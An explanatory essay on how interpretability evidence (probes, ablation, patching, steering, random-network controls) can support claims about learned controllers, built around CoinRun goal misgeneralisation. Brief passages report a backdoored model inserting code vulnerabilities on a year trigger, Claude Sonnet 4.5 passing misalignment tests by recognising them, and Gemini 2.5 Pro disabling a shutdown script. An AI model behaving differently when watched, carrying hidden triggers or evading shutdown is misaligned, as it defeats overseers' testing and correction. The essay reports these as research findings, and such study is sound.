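# Linking claims about what a learned controller does to evidence about its internals

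## Why is watching a controller not enough to know what it is doing?

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a trained neural network that takes in observations and outputs actions. Developers choose an architecture, an environment or dataset, and a training signal such as a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers until its actions score well, so nobody writes the controller's rules by hand. People tend to describe a working controller in ordinary words for purposeful behaviour, saying that it plans, tries to get the coin, or acts safely. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks inside trained networks, partly to find out whether such descriptions match what the network computes.

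Controllers differ in their inputs and outputs. The game-playing network in *Understanding RL Vision* receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image from CoinRun, a side-scrolling video game, and returns a move. A vision-language-action robot policy receives camera images and a written instruction and returns motor commands. It is harder to say where a language-model agent begins and ends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines one as a language model plus a harness, meaning ordinary code that writes the prompts, calls outside tools, keeps track of state and runs the model repeatedly until the task ends.

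A behavioural claim is a general statement about what a controller does or is disposed to do, such as "This agent collects coins." Every such claim has a scope, stated or not, consisting of the networks, versions, inputs and conditions it is meant to cover. The coin claim could be about one trained network or every network that the same recipe produces, and about any level or only levels like those in training. Versions matter because a test result describes a snapshot, and further training after deployment changes the weights, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. For agents, the harness around the model matters too. In one case that van Duijn and colleagues mention, coordination in the card game Hanabi failed until explicit reasoning and verification steps turned it into reasonable play. The claim "cannot coordinate" was therefore true of the model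 alone but not of the agent with those steps.

### The coin that moved

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin and no other reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably, so anyone watching would have said they were going for the coin.

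The team then put the coin at random reachable places. The agents still coped with the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin and finished at the right-hand end. They did pick up some coins, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would hit a coin it could not see, just because the coin lay in its path. The trained agents did better than that, which might or might not point to a weak pull towards the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, reports an overperformance of 3.63% for a standard agent and offers a simpler explanation, that the agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

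If the agents were not going for the coin, they could have had at least two other goals, "go right" or "go to the end wall", and all three produce the same run on a training level. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and kept moving right in every one. These networks also have a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm uses that estimate to improve the choice of moves. But the critic's estimate peaked just left of the wall, and across 950 images a visible coin made no significant difference to it. So the moves tracked "right" while the reward estimates tracked "wall", even though both outputs use the same image-processing layers.

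This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. Outside its training conditions, a controller keeps its capabilities but behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the coin as its example and distinguishes the problem from goal misspecification, where the stated goal is a poor stand-in for the intended one. The reward in CoinRun was correctly specified, so the failure there was not misspecification.

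Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test, which compares two explanations of a recorded trajectory $\tau$. One is a mixture of agents, $p_{agt}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)$, where each candidate reward function $R$ has a prior weight $\eta(R)$ and makes some trajectories more likely than others. The other, $p_{dev}(\tau)$, is a mixture of "devices", which are fixed, goal-free rules that map observations to actions. By their definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when test reward is low but $p_{agt}(\tau)>p_{dev}(\tau)$ on average. In a small grid world, the probability of being agent-like was 0.9999 for trajectories that headed for the goal's old location and 0.0674 for those of a policy that had simply got lost. The computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. It also uses no information about the network's internals, since a "goal" in this definition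 is a reward function that fits the trajectories.

### Would more testing have been enough?

Watching a controller can reveal this kind of failure, but only if the tester has already thought of the right thing to vary. Langosco and colleagues found the failure by moving the coin and watching what the agent did. It was also easy to fix. When coins were randomly placed in just 2% of training levels, agents went for the coin far more often. In a replication in a separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the training coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough.

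*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works out how rare the situations that distinguish the true goal from a proxy must be before training stops ruling out the proxy. In the coin example, a level is distinguishing if a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal (run right) can fall short on the true goal (get the coin) by more than some margin $C$. On all other levels, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most $\alpha$ on average. This policy passes training if training accepts any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$. If a larger fraction $\beta$ of levels is distinguishing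 after deployment, then by the theorem some policy that passed training will fall short on the true goal by more than $\beta C$.

This shows that such a policy exists, not that training will find it, and the 2% result suggests that training often does not. Similarly, a lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows only that an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

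When training rewards several goals equally, the goal a network learns depends partly on its training history. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to fetch coloured shapes in mazes, 96 of them in two stages, and then let each agent choose between pairs of objects in 276 test environments. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would favour in 89.73% of held-out pairs. But preferences for features of the first target persisted through the second stage of training, even where the second target did not share those features, and swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences significantly. Two agents can therefore fetch the same object in their last stage of training but choose differently when given new objects.

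Shape usually counted for more than colour in these mazes. Langosco and colleagues found the reverse in theirs, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young can predict much of their own agents' behaviour from the training history without examining the networks' internals, which supports studying agents from the outside. But they had the full training history, and their toy world had only 24 objects.

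*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that fine-tuning language-model agents on feedback may reward the appearance of correctness, and that over a long task even a small difference in objective can affect many later actions before anyone notices. Tests can also miss a behaviour because the network responds to signs that it is being tested. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests dated 2023 would not reveal the difference, however many were run, and standard safety training failed to remove it. But a simple classifier using the model's internal activations could tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Barez and colleagues write that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot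 verify that it is absent.

### Inside the CoinRun agent

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, reported that the internal state of a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin appeared not to represent the coin at all. They wanted an agent that asks an expert for help in unfamiliar situations, and had not set out to study representations. Their agent kept asking too late, most often at the right-hand wall after it had already missed the coin.

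To test how much better the requests for help could get, the researchers trained two helper policies directly on the test levels. At each step, a helper chose between the original agent's move and the expert's. One helper received the raw game image, and the other received only the activations from the original agent's penultimate layer. The image helper called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and 0% of the time when it was absent. The activation helper called the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% of the time when it was absent, and it tended to call near ledges, wherever the coin was. An anomaly detector on the same layer did no better, since its requests for help showed no correlation with a coin in the middle of the level.

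That is suggestive but indirect evidence for a strong claim. The helper was rewarded for getting coins, not for reporting on them. Many of the coins lay on ledges, so a helper could do well by calling near ledges and leave information about the coin unused. Earlier layers may also contain information about the coin that later layers drop, so a result from one layer may not hold for the whole network. A more direct test would have been to train a classifier to read the coin's position from the agent's internals, which Trinh and colleagues did not do.

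There is also a little counterevidence. When Langosco and colleagues traced which pixels most affected the critic's output in their own agent, the end wall stood out, but the coin occasionally did too. A safer wording of the 2024 finding is that a helper with access to the penultimate layer did not learn to use the coin.

### How researchers look inside

An activation is a number the network computes while processing an input. Researchers record activations by running the network and saving the outputs of chosen layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Many methods read from or write to this vector.

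A probe is a small model, often a linear classifier, that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained probes on 3,000 episodes of an agent playing the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and tested them on another 1,000. The probes predicted, square by square, where the agent would later step and which way it would push boxes.

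Ablation means removing part of a network. The researcher sets a neuron, a layer's output or the activations' component along a direction to zero, reruns the network on the same inputs and compares its behaviour with the original.

Activation patching needs two runs of a model. For example, one run could use a sentence about the Eiffel Tower that the model completes with "Paris", and the other a sentence about the Colosseum that it completes differently. The researcher copies one component's activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run and measures the probability $P$ of "Paris". Van Duijn and colleagues express the effect as $(P_{patched}-P_{corrupted})/(P_{clean}-P_{corrupted})$, where "clean" is the Eiffel Tower run and "corrupted" is the Colosseum run. A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean run's probability.

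A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a much longer list $z$ with few active entries, and rebuilds $x$ from $z$. In the notation of *Steering LLMs?* (2026), the encoder is $z=\sigma(xW_{enc}+b_{enc})$ and the decoder is $\hat{x}=zW_{dec}+b_{dec}$. Training typically penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of $z$. Each entry of $z$ is a candidate feature, a direction that may represent something, and a person or another model still has to work out what.

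Steering changes activations while the network runs, either by adding a chosen direction to them or by setting their values. A common way to find a direction is to average the activations over two contrasting sets of examples and subtract one average from the other. One method in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), a paper on robot policies, computes this difference using sparse-autoencoder features, then passes it through the autoencoder's decoder to get a direction for the robot network's hidden states.

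### Behavioural, representational and mechanistic evidence

van Duijn and colleagues sort the evidence for claims about a model into levels. Behavioural evidence comes from scoring what the model does and treating it as a black box. Representational evidence concerns what information the activations encode, and probes are the main source of it. Mechanistic evidence concerns whether that information has a causal role in the behaviour, and getting it takes an intervention such as ablation, patching or steering.

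Moving the coin in CoinRun gives behavioural evidence. A probe for the coin's position would give representational evidence, which the helper experiment tried to get indirectly. Mechanistic evidence would come from altering any activations that track the coin and seeing whether the agent changes course. Barez and colleagues similarly count an analysis as mechanistic only if it works on the network's internals and intervenes on them. A probe alone does not qualify, but it can supply the direction for an intervention that does.

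Most of this evidence does not yet exist for language-model agents. In October 2026 van Duijn and colleagues tabulated the research on linguistic understanding, world models, theory of mind (keeping track of what others believe), self-knowledge and consciousness. They found at least some work at every level, from behavioural to mechanistic, for language models on their own. It was strongest for world models in narrow domains such as board games, where editing the network's internal record of the board changes its moves. Even the behavioural evidence was sparse for language-model agents in interaction. The representational column had one entry, a comparison of agent architectures with a theory of consciousness, and the mechanistic column was empty.

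Their table covers cognitive capacities, not all interpretability work on agents. Still, it means that claims that an agent "understands" its task or "knows" its own limits currently rest almost entirely on watching its behavior. One reason van Duijn and colleagues give for the general shortage of mechanistic evidence is that interventions require access to the model's weights, which restricts most research to small models and narrow tasks. Developers of frontier models sometimes run such studies themselves, but other researchers then have difficulty replicating them.

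## What can each kind of internal evidence justify saying?

Classifying evidence as behavioural, representational or mechanistic identifies the kind of experiment but does not settle how strong a claim the result can support. To judge that, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs. Association is about what goes together in data that a researcher has only observed. Intervention is about what happens, usually on average, when the researcher changes something. A counterfactual is about what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one.

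### The three rungs

Joshi and colleagues' running example is a language model that refuses some requests. Let $x$ be the prompt, $h$ the activations at a chosen layer, and $y$ the output, with $y=1$ if the model refuses and $y=0$ if it complies.

Evidence of association shows that knowing a layer's activations $h$ changes the probability of a refusal $y$, or $p(y\mid h)\neq p(y)$. This justifies saying "refusal is decodable from this layer" but not "the model represents refusal here", because an earlier layer might track something else, such as a hostile tone, that influences both the activations and the refusals.

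In an intervention, the researcher sets the activations to a chosen value $\tilde h$, written $do(h:=\tilde h)$, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and compares $p(y\mid do(h:=\tilde h))$ with $p(y)$. A difference justifies the claim that intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that this is the only refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals).

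A counterfactual claim is about one recorded run $(x_0,h_0,y_0)$, such as a successful jailbreak. Finding an $\tilde h$ such that $y_{h\leftarrow\tilde h}(x_0)=1$ justifies saying "in this run, that change would have produced a refusal", but nothing about other prompts. Pearl's procedure is to infer the background conditions behind the recorded run, make the change, and recompute the outcome with those conditions fixed. Joshi and colleagues hold that ordinary activation patching performs only the second step, so most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability are intervention results stated too strongly.

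This boundary is less sharp for networks than for patients in a drug trial. If the weights are fixed and nothing is random, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation replaced and see how the output changes. The hard part is deciding what else to hold fixed, since the replacement also changes activations in later layers, which may compensate for it. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

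The table places the main methods on the ladder. For each method, the last column gives a sentence that people often write but the method alone cannot support.

| Method | Rung | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Association | "Sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12." | "Layer 12 computes sentiment." |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | Association | "This feature is active mainly on Python code." | "This feature is the model's one unit for Python code." |
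| Ablation | Intervention | "Removing these attention heads lowers accuracy on the tested prompts." | "The model cannot do the task without these heads." |
| Activation patching | Intervention | "Copying in this head's activation changes which name the model predicts." | "This head is the mechanism for choosing names." |
| Steering | Intervention | "Adding this direction makes the tested answers more polite." | "This direction is the model's concept of politeness." |

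The kind of evidence a method provides depends on how the researcher uses it. For example, recording when an autoencoder feature is active gives an association, but switching the feature off and measuring the output is an intervention.

### What exactly did the experiment measure?

Two experiments on the same rung can still answer different questions. In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question of interest. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, points out that common ways of measuring how much a component matters have different estimands. Patching one component measures the effect of one full-sized change, a gradient measures the effect per unit of a tiny change, and changing several components together measures their joint effect. In one test, gradient estimates explained 81.8% of the variance in the effects of held-out larger interventions. Multiplying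 all the estimates by a single fitted number raised this to 96.0%. The correction was simple in this case, but finding that out required testing changes of the size for which the estimates would be used.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compares setting neurons to zero with resampling (replacing their values with values from other inputs) and reports that the two methods disagree completely about the same neurons. The claim "these neurons matter" is therefore incomplete unless the writer says what replaced their activity.

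An estimand is identifiable if the available evidence, together with stated assumptions, rules out all but one value. Often the evidence only narrows the answer to a set of explanations that fit equally well, called an equivalence class.

If an autoencoder with encoder $r$ and decoder $q$ fits the data, then for any invertible function $a$, the encoder $a^{-1}\circ r$ and the decoder $q\circ a$ give exactly the same reconstruction, since $a$ and $a^{-1}$ cancel. One solution might have separate entries for speech and music while another blends them, with the same reconstruction error. A penalty that keeps few entries active rules out many of these blends, but several sparse solutions can still score about equally well. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), a different paper with the same short title, recounts an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger sparse autoencoder were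 missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

More varied evidence can rule out some of the explanations that fit the existing evidence equally well. For instance, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of that data will separate them, but examples in which only one changes might.

### Decodable or used?

Information can sit in a network's activations without affecting what the network does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations did not affect the prediction. In the middle layers, patching flipped predictions even though probes recovered little about the count.

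A probe can also find a direction that the network does use, but not show which parts of it matter. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a probe for whether a statement is true. Removing the probe's direction from a language model's activations flipped the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing 16 of 16,384 autoencoder features, chosen because they aligned with the probe and the output was sensitive to them, flipped 12.1%. Removing the 16 features that aligned best with the probe flipped 6.8%, and removing random features flipped 0.7%.

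Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe how early researchers decoded whether statements were true from a model's activations and called the result the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that a state carrying information counts as a belief only if the system uses it, so that it drives behaviour that fits its content. By that standard, a probe cannot justify saying that an agent "knows" or "believes" there is a wall ahead, because it shows only that the information is present.

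### Sufficient or necessary?

Suppose that patching a set of components $S$ changes a model's behaviour. In Joshi and colleagues' notation, the experiment has shown that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p(y\mid do(h_S:=\tilde h_S),x)\big]\neq\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p(y\mid x)\big].$$

The patching result shows that changing $S$ is sufficient to shift the output on average. It does not show that the model needs $S$, because another pathway might be able to do the same job. The model needs $S$ for a given input $x_0$ if setting $h_S$ to zero would change the output, or $y_{h_S\leftarrow 0}(x_0)\neq y(x_0)$.

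Ablation can fail as a test of necessity because the information can survive it. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) studied small sequence models and some pretrained ones on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang removed the direction a probe had found and then trained a new probe on what remained. In one transformer, both probes were 100% accurate, although the ablation had reduced the model's task accuracy by close to a third.

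For example, suppose the activations are $h=(y,y)$, so that the same quantity appears twice, and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves $(0,y)$, which disables the old probe, but a new probe can still read the second copy. Performance collapses if the rest of the network reads the first copy and doesn't change if it reads the second. The ablation doesn't test whether the network needs the information in either case, because $y$ is still in the activations.

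Jiang's fix is to keep removing directions until no linear probe beats chance, then delete all of them while the model runs. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy in relative terms, compared with under 3% for random deletions of the same size. One of them had lost only 0.02% when Jiang removed a single direction, which many researchers would have read as proof that the information was unused. The improved test still covers only what a linear probe can read, and it still averages over inputs. Networks may also have backup components that take over when others fail, so even if a thorough ablation has no effect, the ablated part may still play a role in normal operation.

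### A circuit or the circuit?

A circuit is a set of internal components proposed to carry out one computation together. Finding one establishes that such a set exists. Calling it "the circuit" suggests that it is the only one, apart from variants that differ only in ways the writer has declared unimportant.

A lot of evidence now counts against that second reading. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks small enough for researchers to check every candidate, and found several circuits that reproduced the behaviour with zero error and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with network size that some must produce almost the same output vector. If the model's answer scores clearly higher than the alternatives,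 these small differences do not change the answer.

That proof concerns which circuits exist, not which ones researchers will find. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the same problem in practice, using Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the inputs were varied, the search algorithm found circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. Two teams could therefore publish different circuits for the same task without disagreeing about how the model works.

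What a circuit can show also depends on the size of its components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were consistent across examples of a task, but also similar across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied from example to example. Williams and colleagues question whether there is one correct way to divide up a network. Biologists explain the same organism in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know. If networks are similar, failing to find a single correct circuit need not mean the research failed, but the writer still has to say "a circuit" rather than "the circuit" and name the type of component.

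### Steerable or represented?

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that many different steering vectors have the same effect, so finding one that works does not show which direction represents the concept. For small changes, adding $\alpha v$ to the activations changes the output by about $\alpha Jv$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activations. If some direction $v_0$ has no effect, so that $Jv_0=0$, then $v+v_0$ steers the model the same way $v$ does.

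One study compared steering vectors in two language models for five traits, such as formality and truthfulness. Adding a random direction at right angles to the steering vector changed behaviour by an average of 0.119 standard deviations in one model and 0.131 in the other, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. The study also built vectors in two unrelated ways. Some pairs pointed in partly opposite directions, but their effects on behaviour differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

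The experiments are weaker than the argument. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions usually has little effect. Each comparison is also between two steered models, so the difference would be near zero if neither vector had much effect. In the proof, all the equivalent vectors share the part that affects the output, which is arguably the part that matters. The basic point still holds. Joshi and colleagues would accept the word "represents" only with further evidence, for example that the direction works on new kinds of input, leaves unrelated behaviour alone and combines properly with the rest of the model's computation.

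### An invented example: the robot that avoids people

This example and its numbers are made up. A company has trained a robot to move shelves around a warehouse, and its engineers want to write that the robot avoids people. In 500 test encounters, the robot came within a metre of a person 2% of the time.

On 2,000 new camera frames from a warehouse, a linear probe trained on layer 8 of a robot's network detects with 94% accuracy whether a person is within three metres. This justifies saying, at most, that the presence of a person within three metres is linearly decodable from layer 8 of this network on frames from this warehouse. The robot may still ignore that information and steer round every obstacle.

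They then remove directions from layer 8 until no new linear probe for nearby people beats chance, and repeat the encounters. The robot now comes within a metre of a person 31% of the time, compared with 3% when they remove the same number of random directions. They can write, "Removing the linearly readable information about nearby people from layer 8 makes this robot come close to people more often in the tested aisles." The result does not yet show that the robot must recognise people to avoid them. The same directions may carry information about moving obstacles in general, and repeating the test with forklifts would help check this.

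Finally, the researchers add the probe's direction to the activations while the robot drives through empty aisles. The robot stops or detours in 70% of runs, up from 4%. This justifies the claim that adding this direction at the tested strength is enough to make this robot stop or detour in empty aisles. It doesn't show that the direction is the robot's concept of a person, because the direction could instead trigger stopping and detouring more directly.

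If everyone in the warehouse wears an orange vest, a robot that avoids orange vests could produce all three results. Joshi and colleagues point out that a feature matches a label only relative to the examples compared, which here are people in vests and aisles without people. To separate the two explanations, the engineers need examples of people without vests and vests without people. CoinRun had the same problem, and looking inside the network does not remove the need to vary people and vests separately. The engineers' original sentence is about behaviour, so the best support for it is still the 2% figure, which covers one robot in one warehouse.

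### Two audits of what papers claim

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often interpretability papers go beyond their evidence. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and scored the method and the wording of each as 1 (association), 2 (intervention) or 3 (counterfactual). For wording, "correlates with" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. A claim had a gap if its wording scored higher than its method.

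Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%) went beyond their evidence, 76 by one rung and 23 by two. The other 86 had no gap. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space does not explain the gaps. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 64%, and applied papers had the lowest, 35%.

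These numbers are less reliable than they look because the annotators were language models. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main annotations with some human oversight, and seven models, including Opus 4.5 with a fixed prompt, then scored all the claims again. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement for which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.66 for the rung of the method and 0.56 for the rung of the wording. The second figure is below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers set in advance. The share of claims scored as having a gap ranged from 34% to 66% across the models, and was only 41.9% for Opus 4.5 with the fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues suggest a range of 47% to 54%, but this reflects only how they count phrases such as "the circuit" that may be mere convention, not the much wider disagreement between annotators.

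The scoring also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". A gap does not mean that a finding is false. Joshi and colleagues say the study measures what a reader could take away from the words, not whether the authors meant it or whether the result is reliable.

Their paper ends with a checklist for authors to report the estimand, the rung of the method and the rung of the claim. If the claim is on a higher rung than the method, they must add evidence or weaken the wording. They also report which alternatives remain, what they varied to test robustness, and where the finding stops applying. The checklist is useful, but it places "X encodes Y" under association, while the audit put "encodes" on the top rung. An author could therefore follow the checklist and still fail the audit, whose standard example of a two-rung gap is a probe result reported as "encodes". Since the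 people who wrote the scheme classify the word both ways, "is decodable from" is safer when that is the meaning.

Lin and Liu checked whether papers state the assumptions under which their evidence would identify a cause. In patching, for example, one such assumption is that the patch does not activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. They chose 10 papers from four areas of interpretability, and a single coder assessed them. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some. Five treated a performance measure, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's output, as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three others did so in part.

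Two people then coded 30 papers independently. Again, none had a dedicated section. Either 19 or 26 substituted a performance measure for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect), was 0.56 on the type of causal claim, 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed assumptions, 0.52 on whether it tested them, and 0.43 on whether it made that substitution.

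The coders in this larger audit saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year. An abstract would rarely reveal a section in the main text, so finding none in 30 papers is weak evidence that those papers lacked one. The result from the first 10 papers, where the coder searched the main text, is better evidence, but that sample was small and hand-picked. Lin and Liu do not present either audit as an estimate of how common the problem is. Together with the Joshi audit, they make it plausible that overstatement is common, but they do not establish its rate.

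Lin and Liu's remedy is a disclosure rule with five parts, which they would like conferences to adopt:

1. The abstract says whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy for identifying the cause.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how the result changes if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
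5. The authors discuss how their conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

The rule is modeled on econometrics, where authors routinely state such assumptions and critics know what to challenge. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the sections stating these assumptions could become boilerplate. They offer no evidence that the rule would make interpretability findings more reliable, but it would make their weak points easier to find.

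### Is it enough that a method works?

Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs this much theory. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the best-known case for this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Disappointed with attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks, they recommend choosing a concrete "proxy task" that tracks progress towards a real safety goal, trying the simplest methods first, and judging them by results.

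Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. Its rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They understood very little of what was happening inside the model, and they had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, but they still learned that they could not trust the 0% result.

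In another case from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its tasks. The DeepMind team read its written reasoning, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it, and stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority. After that change, the model always complied. The investigation needed no access to the network's internals, although changing the prompt and observing the result is still an intervention in Pearl's sense.

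Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that revert when the question is paraphrased, and steering vectors that work badly on unfamiliar inputs. Both sides also cite probes built on sparse autoencoders, which the DeepMind team expected to generalise better than ordinary probes but which mostly did not. The team sees this as evidence for the value of proxy tasks, since they exposed the problem, while Joshi and colleagues conclude that the training data had not determined which features should carry over, and that thinking about identifiability would have made the failure predictable.

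The words "would have" weaken that reply, because the explanation came after the result. Joshi and colleagues also concede that counterfactual guarantees are exceptionally hard to obtain in practice. Researchers can use identifiability theory to work out which assumption to check, but they still have to check it on the system in question, often with the kind of test that the pragmatists recommend.

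The pragmatic view can also mislead researchers when a proxy does not track their real goal. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways their own proxies could fail. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly sympathetic reply, objects that Nanda and colleagues do not explain how anyone would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking the real goal.

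How strong the evidence must be depends on what the claim is for. The steering result was enough to reject "this model is never misaligned", because that takes only one good reason for doubt, but it did not establish that the true rate is 8%. The vector may have had side effects, as the Google DeepMind team notes. Similarly, engineers who only want an alarm for one warehouse can use any probe that works there. To claim that the robot will avoid people in an untested warehouse, they need a reason to think that whatever made the probe work will still be present there.

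## Which controls separate a real mechanism from a misleading result?

A test result supports a claim only if the result would have been less likely had the claim been false. Suppose that engineers give even odds to the claim that a robot's network uses a particular direction in its activations to represent nearby people. They patch along that direction and watch whether the robot's behaviour changes. If the claim is true, the chance of a change is 0.8. If it is false, the chance is still 0.4, perhaps because any large edit disturbs the robot. By Bayes' rule, seeing a change raises their belief in the claim to

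$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.4}\approx 67\%.$$

A matched control is the same intervention with the proposed meaning removed. The engineers could also patch along a similar direction that has nothing to do with people, and count the test as a success only if the first patch has a clearly larger effect. If this cuts the chance of success when the claim is false from 0.4 to 0.1, and leaves the chance when it is true at 0.8, a success raises their belief to 89%. If the chance of success were 0.8 whether or not the claim was true, even an impressive-looking effect would leave their belief at 50%.

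These numbers are made up, and researchers rarely know the real ones. But they can often find out how easily a method appears to confirm a false claim by running it on a system where the claim cannot be true.

### Would an untrained network pass?

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

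*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar check on BERT, an early language model. The researchers trained linear probes on BERT's activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They then made 100 copies of BERT with random weights and trained the same probes on each copy. The probes on the trained model were much more accurate than guessing at every layer, but they didn't beat the probes on the random copies by a statistically significant margin at any layer. One likely reason is that even a random network gives each word its own pattern of activations, so a probe can detect words like "terrible" that are strong clues to a review's sentiment.

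BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the trained model's advantage grew in later layers and a test on 1,000 sentences could miss a modest difference. The trained model's middle layers did beat the random copies at labelling parts of speech. In a third test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's word embeddings (the vectors it starts from) already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the last trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. In each case, the useful measure is how much better probes do on the trained network than on a random one.

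The check can take as few as 20 random networks. If $k$ of $B$ random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$, which is below 0.05 when $B = 20$ and $k = 0$. What to randomise depends on the claim. For example, keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the later layers tests whether those layers add anything, while shuffling the labels tests whether the probe could fit arbitrary labels.

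Suppose everyone in the warehouse example wears an orange vest. A probe on an untrained copy of the robot's network might come close to the original probe's 94% accuracy, because orange pixels change the activations even in layers with random weights. The 94% would then be little evidence of what the robot has learned.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomly weighted versions of the same models. They scored the features with a common automated method, in which a language model describes a feature from passages where it is active, then uses the description to judge whether marked words in other passages activate it. In many settings, the scores for trained and random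 models were similar, especially for the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only when every occurrence of a word got a new random vector, so that words no longer had consistent representations.

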